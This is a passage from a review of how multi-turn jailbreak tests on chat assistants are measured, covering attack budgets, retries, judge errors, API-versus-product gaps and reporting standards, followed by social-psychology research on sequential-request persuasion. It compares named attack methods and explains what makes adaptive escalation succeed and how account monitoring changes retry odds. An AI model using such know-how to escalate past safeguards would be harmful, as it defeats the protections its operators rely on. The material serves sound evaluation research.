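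Anthropic's description of these tests leaves out the number of turns, how the simulated user orders its requests, and when a conversation stops. Length strongly affects the results because Anthropic reports the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. With a 5% risk of failure at each turn, a model would pass 77% of five-turn conversations but only 36% of twenty-turn conversations. The stopping rule also matters because a simulated user who gives up after one refusal is much easier to withstand than one who keeps going. Anthropic reports no comparison between orderings, so readers can't tell from the results whether revealing the intent gradually made the tests harder.

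Anthropic gives more detail about rewind-attacker, publishing both the limit of 400 calls and the number of runs. Publishing the full specifications of the simulated users could help attackers, but publishing the typical number of turns and the stopping rule would help them very little.

Anthropic's reviewers noticed that Mythos 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation. Results for each turn would show how often and how late this happened.

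The choice of starting history also affects the rate. In the multi-turn child-safety tests, the model responded appropriately in 84% of conversations without a system prompt and in 100% with the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer app. Anthropic reports both rates, so readers can separate the model's own behaviour from the product's.

The suites also change over time. The influence-operations suite replaced an older one, and Anthropic updated its tests on tracking and surveillance for Claude Sonnet 5 to keep up with new threats. Changing the tests makes them less likely to become outdated, as the fixed tests in Huang and colleagues' study had. But it also means that models are best compared within one system card, where Anthropic gives updated results for the older models, rather than across cards.

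Comparing companies is even harder because they score conversations differently. For its tests with simulated users, described in the previous section, OpenAI reports the share of replies that comply with its policies. If an assistant gives one bad reply in every ten-reply conversation, it scores 90% by OpenAI's measure and 0% by Anthropic's.

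## How much of a measured success rate comes from the conversation itself?

Someone who wants a prohibited answer can hold a ten-message conversation, or can make the same request in ten new conversations and keep the best reply. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A direct ask that works 5% of the time works at least once in ten independent tries about 40% of the time. A ten-message conversation that succeeds 35% of the time therefore succeeds seven times as often as one direct ask but less often than ten direct asks, so it shows no benefit from its sequence of messages.

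A fair comparison between a multi-turn conversation and repeated direct requests gives both the same number of model calls and the same number of scored replies. Ten direct requests match a ten-turn conversation on both counts if the judge scores every reply. If the judge scores only the conversation's last reply, no single comparison can match both. Comparing that reply with the reply to one direct request shows whether the history changed the model's answer. Comparing the conversation with ten direct requests shows whether an attacker gains anything by building up the history. Restarts also count, so a method that may run a five-turn conversation ten times should be compared with 50 direct requests.

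Testers have to run the retries because they can't calculate the result from an average success rate. Suppose the direct ask succeeds 5% of the time across all target requests. If every request has a 5% chance, ten tries raise the rate to 40%. If one request in ten has a 50% chance and the others have none, ten tries raise it to 10%. In the *SoK* experiment described earlier, direct asks succeeded for 12% of requests on GPT-4o. If every request had a 12% chance on each independent try, ten tries would reach 72%, but persistence reached only 18%. Differences between requests probably explain much of the shortfall. The retries also shared one conversation, so they weren't independent.

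Unequal numbers of tries have distorted published comparisons before. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study of single-turn attacks on Llama 2, now an old model, that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The study's own method could pick the best of 392 replies, while the rival had only one. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with the model set to give unusually random replies, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. For comparison, an earlier test of 17 attack methods, which used a different judge, reported 88% for the best method on that model.

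Some of those 160 requests weren't harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. A high success rate for direct requests can therefore mean that the test set is too mild. No sequence of turns can raise the success rate much on requests the assistant would grant anyway.

Even without retries, an attack's success rate can include unsafe replies that the model would have given without the attack. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent eight open-weight models the same harmful requests with and without single-message attacks. The share of unsafe replies was 18.65% with the attacks and 11.08% without them, so the attacks accounted for less than half of the first figure. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack, possibly because they recognised the form of the attack or failed to understand the altered request.

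### Five multi-turn attacks under the same rules

*MT-JailBench* is the most detailed comparison of multi-turn attacks under equal conditions. Zhang and colleagues ran five published methods against GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two versions of Llama 3, using the same 159 harmful behaviours. The methods were Crescendo, Chain of Attack, ActorBreaker, Foot-In-The-Door and XTeaming.

In the original set-up, each method had its own judge and the budget its designers had chosen, which allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target. Zhang and colleagues then applied two controls. The common budget allowed at most ten exchanges and three retries per turn, with no restarts. The stricter scoring counted a success only if three different judges agreed. The table gives the percentage of behaviours for which each method succeeded.

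| Target | Method | Own budget, own judge | Common budget, own judge | Own budget, three judges | Common budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Crescendo | 74.2 | 79.3 | 64.8 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4o | Chain of Attack | 92.5 | 80.5 | 49.1 | 44.7 |
| GPT-4o | ActorBreaker | 64.8 | 30.8 | 43.4 | 19.5 |
| GPT-4o | Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8 | 79.3 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4o | XTeaming | 87.9 | 71.7 | 72.6 | 59.8 |
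| GPT-5 | Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |
| GPT-5 | Chain of Attack | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| GPT-5 | ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5 | Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | XTeaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |

The budget mattered most for ActorBreaker, whose success rate fell by 20 to 36 points across the four targets, while Crescendo's changed by at most 5 points. The judge mattered most for Foot-In-The-Door. When all three judges had to agree, its rate on GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6%, while Crescendo's fell only from 74.2% to 64.8%.

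Together, the two controls changed the ranking of attacks on GPT-5. Chain of Attack dropped from first place to third, and Crescendo, which GPT-5 had appeared to resist best, rose from last to second. Success rates across the five methods fell from 24.1–81.1% to 7.6–25.2%.

Zhang and colleagues call Crescendo the strongest method on three of the four targets under both controls. But it led XTeaming on those targets by 4 to 8 points, and with 159 behaviours the margin of error for such a difference is about 11 points if the runs are independent. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that Crescendo and XTeaming did better than most of the other methods.

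The stricter rates may be too low. If three judges each recognised 90% of real successes, and their mistakes were independent, all three would agree on only 73% of them. A method guided by a lenient judge may also have stopped once that judge recorded a success, when a stricter judge would have made it continue. The 17.6% for Foot-In-The-Door may therefore understate what the method could achieve with a better judge.

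The comparison doesn't include repeated direct requests under the same budget, so it ranks conversations against one another without showing how much conversation itself adds. A direct request with a 2% chance of success on every behaviour would reach 18.3% in ten tries, which is Crescendo's rate on GPT-5 under both controls. If direct requests never worked on GPT-5, the whole 18.3% would be due to the conversation. On GPT-4o, a direct request would need a chance of nearly 11% on every behaviour to match Crescendo's 67.3%. That seems unlikely given how little persistence achieved on GPT-4o in *SoK*, so the conversation probably contributed a lot there.

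### What made the stronger methods work

Zhang and colleagues also started from Crescendo and replaced one part at a time with the corresponding part of another method. Changing how Crescendo wrote its messages lowered success substantially. Changing how it reworded failed messages, or when it retried and restarted, had more moderate effects.

Crescendo and XTeaming write each message in response to the assistant's last reply, whereas the other three methods plan their messages in advance. Responding to the replies seemed to matter most, but the methods differ in other ways too, and Zhang and colleagues say only that this may explain the result. A cleaner test would run one message-writing model twice with the same plan and hide the assistant's replies from it in one of the runs.

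Using many different strategies mattered less than one might expect. Crescendo follows one fixed strategy, but random variation makes each run different, and repeated runs quickly reached a high success rate. XTeaming used a new strategy for every run, but it improved more slowly and ended at about the same level. The number of named strategies in a test suite is therefore a poor measure of how thoroughly it searches. The number of runs is more informative, since even a single strategy benefits from retries.

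Some turns in a successful conversation may also be unnecessary. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) took successful attacks by two automated methods, deleted the earliest user messages and ran the rest in a new conversation with fresh replies. They looked for the shortest ending that did about as well as the original. In 111 successful five-turn attacks, this ending contained 51% of the messages on average. In two-turn attacks, the last message alone was enough about 54% of the time for one method and 64% for the other.

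The last message still differs from a direct request, because the attacker wrote it after reading earlier replies. Wei and colleagues point out that the attacker may have needed the deleted turns to find the later messages. Those turns belong in the attacker's budget even if a replay succeeds without them. The method may also overstate how much of the conversation is unnecessary. If each shortened version ran only once, a version that rarely works could succeed by luck and count as sufficient. Comparing the success rates of the short and full versions over many runs would avoid this problem.

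### How judging errors can look like an effect of conversation

Suppose the true success rate is α, the judge recognises a share T of real successes, and it wrongly flags a share F of safe replies. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is then

Tα + F(1 − α).

Two models with the same true success rate of 50% can have measured rates of 46% and 60%, even though the judge is right 80% of the time on both. This happens when the judge misses more successes on the first model and counts more failed attacks as successes on the second.

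The judge's errors can also create a false difference between conversations and direct asks. Suppose the true success rate is 5% for both, and the judge correctly flags 90% of successes (T) in both. Failed direct asks mostly end in short refusals, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of these failures (F). Failed conversations end in long, ambiguous replies, and the judge wrongly flags 20% of them. The measured rates are then 6.4% for direct asks and 23.5% for conversations, and the judge's errors account for the entire 17-point difference. If people check a sample of replies from each condition, the tester can estimate T and F separately for each and recover the true rate as (measured rate − F) / (T − F).

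False alarms also accumulate with retries. A judge that wrongly flags 3% of safe replies has a 26% chance of flagging at least one of ten safe replies, if its errors are independent. A fair comparison therefore needs the same number of scored replies on each side, even when the extra replies are all harmless.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined single-turn attacks on four open-weight models. It reports that people checked 6,642 replies that one automated judge had marked as harmful, and agreed with the judge on only 1,437, or 22%. The attack that generated the most candidate replies, up to 10,000 per request, had the highest apparent success rate in one comparison and the lowest after correction for false alarms.

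Four other judges, tested on a balanced selection of these replies, did little better than chance. This result may not carry over to ordinary replies, because the sample contained only replies that one judge had already flagged and so left out the plain refusals that are easy to score. The finding is more worrying for tests that search through many replies and stop at the first one a judge flags, because such a search produces this kind of sample.

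Model judges can also undercount safety events. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), two model judges recorded far fewer than human raters did when scoring the same conversations, so a tester can't assume that automated scoring exaggerates the danger.

Judges that use current models still disagree. *X-AgentRed* (2026), which tests AI agents rather than chat assistants, reports a harmful-outcome rate for GPT-5.6 Sol of 46.0% with Claude Opus 5 as judge and 23.6% with GPT-5.6 as judge. Both judges found harm in only 19.6% of the scenarios. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate was lower with Claude Opus 5 as judge (16.4%) than with GPT-5.6 (19.6%). Each judge was therefore more lenient than the other towards its own developer's model. This is consistent with a bias towards related models, but four targets are too few to establish one.

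Part of the disagreement is about what success means. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that many took their criteria from an earlier dataset, classifier or judge prompt without stating them. When the researchers scored the same replies with eight evaluators, the choice of evaluator and cutoff changed the success rates and, in one comparison, which model looked more robust. In *When Scanners Lie* (2026), two evaluators disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories. Multi-turn tests may be especially prone to such disagreement because they produce many partial answers. In Owiredu-Ashley's 15 conversations, the judges differed in how often they gave the middle score, for partial compliance.

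### Judges that read the whole conversation

Showing a judge the earlier turns helps it recognise an answer given in parts, but those turns also contain the user's attempts to get that answer, which might make a harmless final reply look worse.

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had each of three open-weight models talk to a second copy of itself that pursued one of two harmful goals. They scored every reply, including those after the first failure, so the share of safe replies could have risen again, unlike a cumulative rate. It fell from 85–100% for the first reply to 15–44% for the 51st. But a single classifier produced all the scores, and Salmani and Lewis note that the increasingly adversarial context may influence full-conversation scoring, so some of the decline could come from the classifier.

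*Jagged Judges* (2026), an August study from Meta, tested how stable such verdicts are when nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, act as judges, mostly on borderline cases. The judges changed 2–9% of their verdicts when researchers asked again without new information, 25–71% under scripted objections, and 62–91% when another model argued against them. Nobody argues with the judge in an ordinary red-team test, so 2–9% is the most relevant figure.

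One of the study's datasets is a set of Anthropic's red-team conversations. On a safe-or-unsafe scale, scripted objections changed an average of 24% of verdicts on these conversations, compared with 25% on WildGuard, a dataset of single prompts and replies. The judges were therefore about as stable on whole conversations as on single exchanges. But the datasets differ in more than length, and the study didn't score the same final reply with and without the turns before it. That comparison would show whether context biases the verdict, and a red team could run it on its own transcripts with little extra work.

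Disagreement between judges helps to find doubtful cases. In *Jagged Judges*, the stronger the initial majority among the nine models, the less likely a verdict was to change later. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which its judges agreed almost unanimously and still contradicted the human labels. A red team can use disagreement to choose which replies people should check first, but it also needs people to check a random sample of the replies on which the judges agree.

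### A model is not the whole product

Most of these studies reach models through an API, the interface developers use to build software. The public mostly uses finished products such as the ChatGPT app, to which the company adds a system prompt, filters, memory and account monitoring. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, argues that API tests reveal too little about how these products behave with people. It also warns that companies often update models without announcing it, so a model may change between two tests even if its name stays the same.

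Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, found that models were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on ordinary questions through the API than in the corresponding chatbots. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 through the API. Changing the system prompt, the randomness and the reasoning settings did not reliably close the gap between API and chatbot. This suggests that a tester can't recreate a product simply by copying its system prompt into an API request. The tests measured accuracy, so they don't show whether safeguards are stronger or weaker in the product.

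The API doesn't always give access to the model alone, either. Zhang and colleagues caution that their results for closed models may reflect the companies' safety classifiers and monitoring as well as the models themselves.

Monitoring of accounts changes the arithmetic of retries. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, gets the account suspended with probability s, and otherwise lets the user try again. The chance of success within k attempts is then

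p/(p + s) × [1 − (1 − p − s)ᵏ].

With p at 5% and s at 10%, ten direct asks succeed 27% of the time instead of 40%, and even unlimited attempts on one account would succeed only 33% of the time. The ten-message conversation with a 35% success rate was no better than retrying through an unmonitored API, but it would be the better method here if its milder messages never led to a suspension. A sequence of turns can therefore help more against a product than against the model inside it. However, monitoring that covers the whole conversation might detect the escalation, and a user with several accounts can start again after a suspension.

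Account suspensions make this harder to test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out closed models partly because submitting harmful queries often got accounts suspended, which could cut runs short and bias the results. A company can test its own product without this problem, and outside testers can ask for an exemption, but tests on an exempt account don't measure how well the monitoring works. It would be most informative to test the model and its filters with exempt accounts, then run a smaller test with ordinary ones.

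### What a report must state

For the detective-novel assistant, an interpretable result might read: "With ten model calls and ten scored replies per attempt, the assistant named the culprit in 24 of 60 escalating conversations and in 9 of 60 sets of ten direct asks." The reader can then see that the conversation added 25 points to what retrying alone achieved. To judge whether that difference is real and where else it might apply, the reader also needs to know:

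- how the tester chose the target requests, whether anyone checked that answering them would break the rules, and whether the requests or scripts had already succeeded on other models;
- what counted as success, including partial answers, and whether the rate is a share of attempts or of goals;
- the limits on turns, retries, restarts and branches, how many calls the test actually used, when a conversation stopped, and how many turns were lost because the attacking model refused to write a message;
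- whether the tester wrote the messages in advance or adapted them, and whether the judge's scores guided the attack;
- which judge scored the replies, with what instructions and cutoff, how much of the conversation it read, and how often it disagreed with people on direct asks and on conversations separately;
- the model version, the date, the system prompt, the filters, the memory and reasoning settings (turning reasoning on halved the success of multi-turn attacks on Grok), and whether the tester used an API or a product;
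- a margin of error that treats repeated attempts at the same goal as related.

None of this requires publishing the attack messages. Maple and colleagues withhold their prompts and detailed attack configurations but keep the evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers.

Testers should also store every reply with its score, turn number and attempt number. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the available logs weren't detailed enough to recompute the rates. With complete logs, another researcher can apply a stricter judge, count only the last reply or cut the budget from 50 calls to ten without attacking the model again.

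## What is known about sequences of requests made to people?

Since the 1960s, social psychologists have compared how people respond to the same target request with and without an earlier request, which is the comparison red-teamers need. Their experiments are usually simpler than a multi-turn test. A stranger makes one earlier request and then the target request, a control group hears only the target request, and the researchers count how many people in each group agree. This research produced the foot-in-the-door, door-in-the-face and low-ball techniques. In the low-ball, the requester makes the terms worse after the person has agreed. The section "Which findings about people carry over to chat assistants?" covers whether language models respond in similar ways.

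### Foot-in-the-door

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the founding experiments on sequences of requests in 1966. In the best-known one, they asked Californians to let a stranger put up a road-safety billboard in their front yard. Two weeks earlier, someone else had asked most of them for a much smaller favour, either to display a small sign or to sign a petition. The sign or petition was about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful.

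| Earlier request | People | Accepted the billboard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small sign about safe driving | 25 | 76.0 |
| Petition about safe driving | 23 | 47.8 |
| Small sign about keeping California beautiful | 21 | 47.6 |
| Petition about keeping California beautiful | 19 | 47.4 |
| None | 24 | 16.7 |

Even a petition on a different subject, presented by a different person, nearly tripled the acceptance rate for the later request. But the groups were small, and the 31-point gain has a margin of error of about 27 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 4 to 58 points.

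Later experiments suggest that it is usually small. Researchers who pool such studies often express the effect as a correlation, r, between receiving the earlier request and granting the target request. With two groups of equal size,

r = (p₁ − p₂) / (2√(p̄(1 − p̄))),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two compliance rates and p̄ is their average. When about half of all participants comply, r is simply the difference between the rates, so r = .15 means 15 percentage points. The best condition in the billboard experiment works out at about r = .59. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), a meta-analysis of the early literature, put foot-in-the-door at r = .17, and that was under optimal conditions.

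The same meta-analysis found that the technique needed a prosocial topic, such as a charity or a public service. The delay between the requests made no difference, but offering an incentive for the first favour did. In an experiment by Zuckerman, Lazzaro and Waldgeir (1979), people were asked by telephone for a 25-minute interview, and 45% of the control group agreed. The rate was 64.3% among people who had given an unpaid five-minute interview two days earlier, and 33.3% among those who had been offered $1.50 for the short interview.

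The technique also fails often. In *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?*, Moussaoui, Blondé and colleagues (2022) quote an earlier review that accepted the effect as real but called the literature "filled with failures to replicate and occasional reversals".

A small first request can reduce compliance with a larger one, depending on who makes the larger request and when. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) had either the same person or someone new make the larger request, either immediately or two days later. Compliance was lower than in the control group when the same person asked again immediately, and higher in the other three conditions. The immediate, same-person condition most resembles a single conversation, although other experimenters have found the usual increase in compliance within one encounter.

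The effect of a first request may also depend on motive. In their first experiment, Moussaoui and colleagues had 184 students at a Swiss university read a story about either helping an elderly person or impressing a job interviewer. They then asked some of the students to wear a badge supporting blood donation, and invited all of them to volunteer for a donation campaign. After the story about helping, the badge multiplied the odds of volunteering by about four (95% interval 1.35 to 12.27). After the story about the interview, it had no clear effect (odds ratio 1.20, 95% interval 0.37 to 3.90). The difference between the two results was not statistically significant. Across all three experiments, a first act of support generally increased later support when people were thinking about helping others, and had no effect or reduced it when they were thinking about looking good.

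An earlier request can make people more likely to agree to a later one even when no requester is present or speaking. *Fund-Raising on the Web* (2001) describes an experiment in which 1,008 people visited a charity's website. Some saw a petition before the donation request, and others went directly to the donation request. The petition increased compliance, although only the order of the web pages varied.

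### Door-in-the-face

Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues (1975), in *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, reversed the order by making the larger request first. Their assistants asked students at Arizona State University to take a group of young offenders on a two-hour trip to the zoo. Of the students who heard this request alone, 16.7% agreed. The assistants first asked another group to volunteer regularly at a juvenile detention centre for two years. These students refused, and 50.0% of them then agreed to the zoo trip.

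The experiment had 72 participants in three equal groups, so the comparison is between 12 of 24 students and 4 of 24. The difference is 33 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 25 points, and corresponds to an r of about .35.

*Does social psychology persist over half a century?* (Genschow, Westfal and colleagues, 2021) reports a replication in Germany, 45 years after the original, that used the same requests and found similar compliance rates. The replication was preregistered, meaning that the researchers committed to their plan in advance. They approached 410 people at the University of Cologne, according to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology's *Do social psychology findings persist over time*. One control group heard a similarly small request before the target request, which the 50.0%-against-16.7% experiment lacked but another experiment in the 1975 paper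 included. The replication is therefore good evidence that the technique works with these requests, but weaker evidence for a gap as large as 33 points.

The pooled door-in-the-face effect is much smaller than the effect in the original study. Five syntheses published between 1984 and 2025 put it between about r = .07 and r = .15, according to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. Another synthesis gives an odds ratio of 1.46, which would raise a compliance rate of 33% to about 42%.

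The door-in-the-face strategy also has a smaller effect on what people do than on what they agree to do. The most recent synthesis, *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025), found r = .14 across 89 comparisons that measured only agreement and r = .08 across 53 that measured behavior. The effect on agreement was larger among students and where few people granted the direct request. The effect on behavior was larger for donations than for volunteering.

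Door-in-the-face works under narrower conditions than foot-in-the-door. Both need a prosocial topic, but door-in-the-face also requires the target request to follow quickly. If the opening request is excessive or illegitimate, compliance can fall below the control group's. Negotiators who detect the tactic trust the other side less, and Harvard's Program on Negotiation warns in *The Door in the Face Technique* that detection could make it less effective over time.

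### The low-ball

In the low-ball technique, unlike in foot-in-the-door, a person agrees to the target action itself before learning its full terms. For example, a car dealer agrees on a price with a customer, then claims to have discovered that the car costs $500 more. The customer may now pay a price they would have rejected at the start. Cialdini and colleagues first tested the technique in 1978.

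Burger and Caputo (2015), in *The low-ball compliance procedure*, pooled 19 published experiments and reported that 53.7% of people complied after a low-ball, against 32.6% of those who heard the more demanding request at the outset. The rows of their table contain 20 more people in each group than the printed totals, but correcting this changes the rates only slightly, to 52.6% and 31.8%. They added up participants across studies, which can mislead when the groups differ in size from study to study, but averaging the 19 differences gives a similar gap of about 22 points.

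The low-ball effect has held up reasonably well since 1978. The gap in compliance was 30 points in the three original experiments and about 20 in the 16 later ones. Fifteen of the 19 experiments found higher compliance after a low-ball, three found lower compliance and one found no difference. However, the review covered only published studies in English, and any unpublished failures would reduce the average.

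All four experiments without a gain raised the cost by at least half. The clearest evidence comes from Wang, Brownstein and Katzev (1989), who asked people to give a total of $2 to a cancer charity. They asked the control group for the full amount from the start, and asked the others for the rest only after they had agreed to a smaller sum.

| Sum first agreed | Gave $2 (%) |
|---|---|
| $1.50 | 40.5 |
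| $1.00 | 18.9 |
| $0.50 | 10.8 |
| None (asked for $2 at once) | 26.3 |

Each group had only 37 or 38 people, so none of the three low-ball groups differs clearly from the control group. But the fall from 40.5% to 10.8% is well outside the margin of error, so a bigger jump in cost did make people less willing to pay the same total.

### Which explanation survives the experiments?

The techniques stop working under different conditions, and this is the best clue to why they work at all.

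| | Foot-in-the-door | Door-in-the-face | Low-ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled effect (r) | .17 | .07 to .15 | .21 |
| After a delay | Still works | Fades | Not compared in the pooled studies |
| With a new requester | Still works | Reverses, unless the original requester stays present | Weakens or disappears |
| Known reversal | The same person asks again immediately | The opening request is excessive or illegitimate | Possibly when the cost rises steeply |

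The usual explanation of foot-in-the-door is self-perception. Someone who signs a petition without being paid or pressured concludes that they are the kind of person who helps, and the larger request then fits this new self-image. This explains why the effect survives a two-week delay and a change of requester, and why payment eliminates it, since a paid person can attribute the favour to the money. If the explanation is right, a more demanding first favour should change the self-image more and so strengthen the effect, but *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* found no sign that it did.

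Robert Rittle (1981) tested self-perception more directly. People who had helped a child with a vending machine rated themselves as only slightly more altruistic than other participants did. Instead, they came to see helping as less likely to lead to trouble. Critics reply that most of the helpers had acted without being asked, so the experiment didn't reproduce the technique.

Self-perception theory also does not easily explain the reversal that Chartrand and colleagues found. If people had concluded from doing a small favour that they were helpful, they should have remained helpful when the same person asked again a minute later. A simpler explanation is that they thought they had done their share.

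A related explanation is that people like to be consistent with what they have already done. *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No* describes two experiments, with 102 and 178 undergraduates, that measured how much each student valued consistency. It reports that reminding students of their earlier helpfulness produced the usual effect in those who valued consistency highly and the opposite effect in those who valued it little. The desire for consistency may therefore drive the effect in some people, but not in everyone.

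Cognitive dissonance theory, which underlies many consistency accounts, predicts that people adjust their attitudes to match their actions, especially if they acted freely. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a large replication in which attitudes changed whether or not people had a free choice. This result weakens the theory, but the replication didn't involve sequences of requests, so it didn't test foot-in-the-door itself.

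Cialdini and colleagues proposed that door-in-the-face works through reciprocal concession. When the requester makes a concession by asking for less, the other person feels obliged to make one too. This explains why the same person must make both requests, and why two small requests in a row didn't help in Cologne, where the requester conceded nothing. It doesn't easily explain why the effect survives a change of requester if the original one stays in the room, because the new requester has made no concession. It also doesn't explain why the topic has to be prosocial, since people often trade concessions when they haggle over used cars.

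Perceptual contrast is a simpler explanation, in which two hours seems small after a two-year commitment. If contrast alone explained the effect, hearing about the large request should be enough to produce it. The third group in the 1975 experiment heard both requests described before answering, and 25.0% agreed to the zoo trip, half the rate among students who had refused the large request first. With 24 students in each group, a gap of 25 points falls just inside the margin of error, so this was a weak test. Stronger evidence against contrast is that the same person has to make both requests, because a small favour should look just as small when someone else asks for it.

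The same fact counts against one version of the guilt account, in which people who feel guilty about turning down one good cause are readier to help the next. *To comply or not comply* (1975) reports an experiment in which a different public service organisation made the second request, for answers to 30 questions. After a large first request, 21.9% of people complied, compared with 33.3% of those who had received no earlier request. After a small first request, 51.9% complied, which is the usual foot-in-the-door result. Guilt towards the person who made the first request could still play a part.

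A newer explanation of the door-in-the-face effect, called social responsibility, holds that people feel a duty to help worthy causes and become more aware of that duty when they refuse. The effect depends on the request being prosocial, which this account explains better than reciprocal concession does. After fifty years, researchers still haven't agreed on an explanation.

Burger and Caputo consider three explanations of the low-ball: commitment to the action, commitment to the person who asked, and fear of looking insincere. In two experiments, the effect shrank or disappeared when a different person announced the worse terms, so commitment to the action can't be the whole explanation. In two others, requesters interrupted people before they could say yes aloud, and fewer of them then accepted the worse terms. This result fits fear of looking insincere, but it also fits both kinds of commitment,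 since people generally feel more bound by what they have said in public.

### Does this explain social engineering?

Social engineering means manipulating people into giving up information or access. A caller might pretend to be from the IT department, ask an employee which software the office uses, and then ask for a password. Accounts of such attacks often describe them in terms of foot-in-the-door, but the experiments above give only limited support for this.

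The requests in these studies were harmless and mostly charitable, and granting them broke no rule. The need for a prosocial topic suggests that a staged attack would have to make the disclosure look like a favour, for example to a colleague locked out of an account. A car dealer using the low-ball reveals the higher price before the buyer makes the final decision, whereas a password thief hides the harm throughout. The failures with steep increases in what was asked may therefore be weak evidence about fraud, where victims often don't know that they are giving up more.

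Field experiments on social engineering have mostly tested the pretext (the false identity or story) rather than the sequence of requests. In a 2007 study of phishing (deceptive messages that try to obtain credentials), Jagatic and colleagues sent students a link to a page that asked for their university login. When the message seemed to come from a friend, 72% entered valid details, compared with 16% when it came from a stranger at the same university. This 56-point gap, produced by a single message, is several times larger than the pooled effect of any request sequence.

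People may also hand over access without being primed by an earlier request. Bullée, Montoya and colleagues (2015) had strangers ask university employees for their office keys. Of the employees who had received no warning, 62.5% handed them over, compared with 37.0% of those who had received information about social engineering beforehand. Because so many people granted the direct request, an earlier request could have increased compliance only to a limited extent.

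Much of what people believe about staged manipulation comes from practitioners. Bullée and colleagues analysed 74 attack scenarios from four books by social engineers, splitting each into steps. Appeals to authority were by far the most common persuasion principle. The analysis usefully describes what social engineers say they do, but the scenarios were all successful attacks, so it can't show which steps helped them succeed. If 80% of successful attacks opened with a small request, and so did 80% of the failed ones that nobody wrote about, the small request would have made no difference.

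The same problem is easier to miss in long-running fraud. If a fraudster contacts 1,000 people about a fake investment, 100 might pay a first $50, and 40 of those might later pay $5,000. Although 40% of the people who made the small payment went on to make the large one, this doesn't show that the small payment persuaded them. The same 40 people, 4% of everyone contacted, might have paid $5,000 if asked directly. In that case, the fraudster only learned from the small payment which 100 people were worth the effort, which is still a good enough reason to ask for it. Interviews with victims, however detailed, can't separate persuasion from this kind of sorting.

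An employer that already runs authorised phishing exercises could test whether answering a harmless request makes staff more likely to comply with a later login request. It would randomly assign staff to receive either the login request alone or a harmless request followed by the same login request, and count everyone originally assigned to each group. Counting only those who answered the harmless message would bias the comparison, because they may already be more likely to comply.

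### Gradual wrongdoing

Experiments on dishonesty are closer to the moral side of social engineering, because participants do or tolerate something they know is wrong. In four laboratory studies, Gino and Bazerman (2009) gave participants the job of catching other people's cheating. Participants were less likely to object when the cheating grew gradually than when it grew all at once, partly because they failed to notice the gradual change.

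The 2009 paper should be read with some caution. Harvard revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation concluded that there had been research misconduct in other papers. Gino denies committing misconduct. The 2009 paper was not among those investigated, but an independent replication of it would be more useful than usual.

Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015) found that, over several rounds, participants were more likely to cheat for a large reward if they had faced smaller temptations first than if the large reward came abruptly. The researchers attribute this to moral disengagement, in which people find reasons why each small offence doesn't count. Prompting participants to be vigilant about avoiding mistakes and losses reduced the effect.

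Both papers compare gradual change with abrupt change, so they come closer to testing escalation than most foot-in-the-door experiments, which have only two steps. But neither involved requests. Participants responded to incentives or watched someone else, and they could gradually begin to do wrong without anyone persuading them. An employee who gives away a password after ten friendly questions may believe throughout that they are helping a colleague, so their case may not involve the same gradual move into wrongdoing.

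## Which findings about people carry over to chat assistants?

The claim that foot-in-the-door works on chat assistants can mean three things. It can mean that an assistant grants a large request more often after granting a small one. It can also mean that the effect depends on the same conditions as in people, for example that it disappears when someone pays for the first favour. Or it can mean that the effect has the same cause in assistants as in people.

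Finding the effect in both people and models doesn't show that it has the same mechanism in both. A person might grant the second request because granting the first changed their self-image, while a model might grant it because its training text contains many conversations in which one helpful answer follows another. Evidence about the conditions under which the effect occurs is better at separating such explanations, but few experiments on models have collected it.

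### The evidence for "parahuman" responses

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment, reported in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*. Their team included Robert Cialdini, who led the original door-in-the-face experiments. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash how to make six regulated substances, each from a different category, such as opioids or stimulants. They chose substances for which the models had sometimes refused and sometimes complied in a pilot.

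The researchers wrote two prompts for each of seven principles of influence, one that used the principle and a control of similar length and tone that didn't. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, 126,000 in total. Compliance, which included partial answers, was 35.3% with the control prompts and 51.3% with the prompts that used a principle.

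| Principle | Control (%) | With the principle (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
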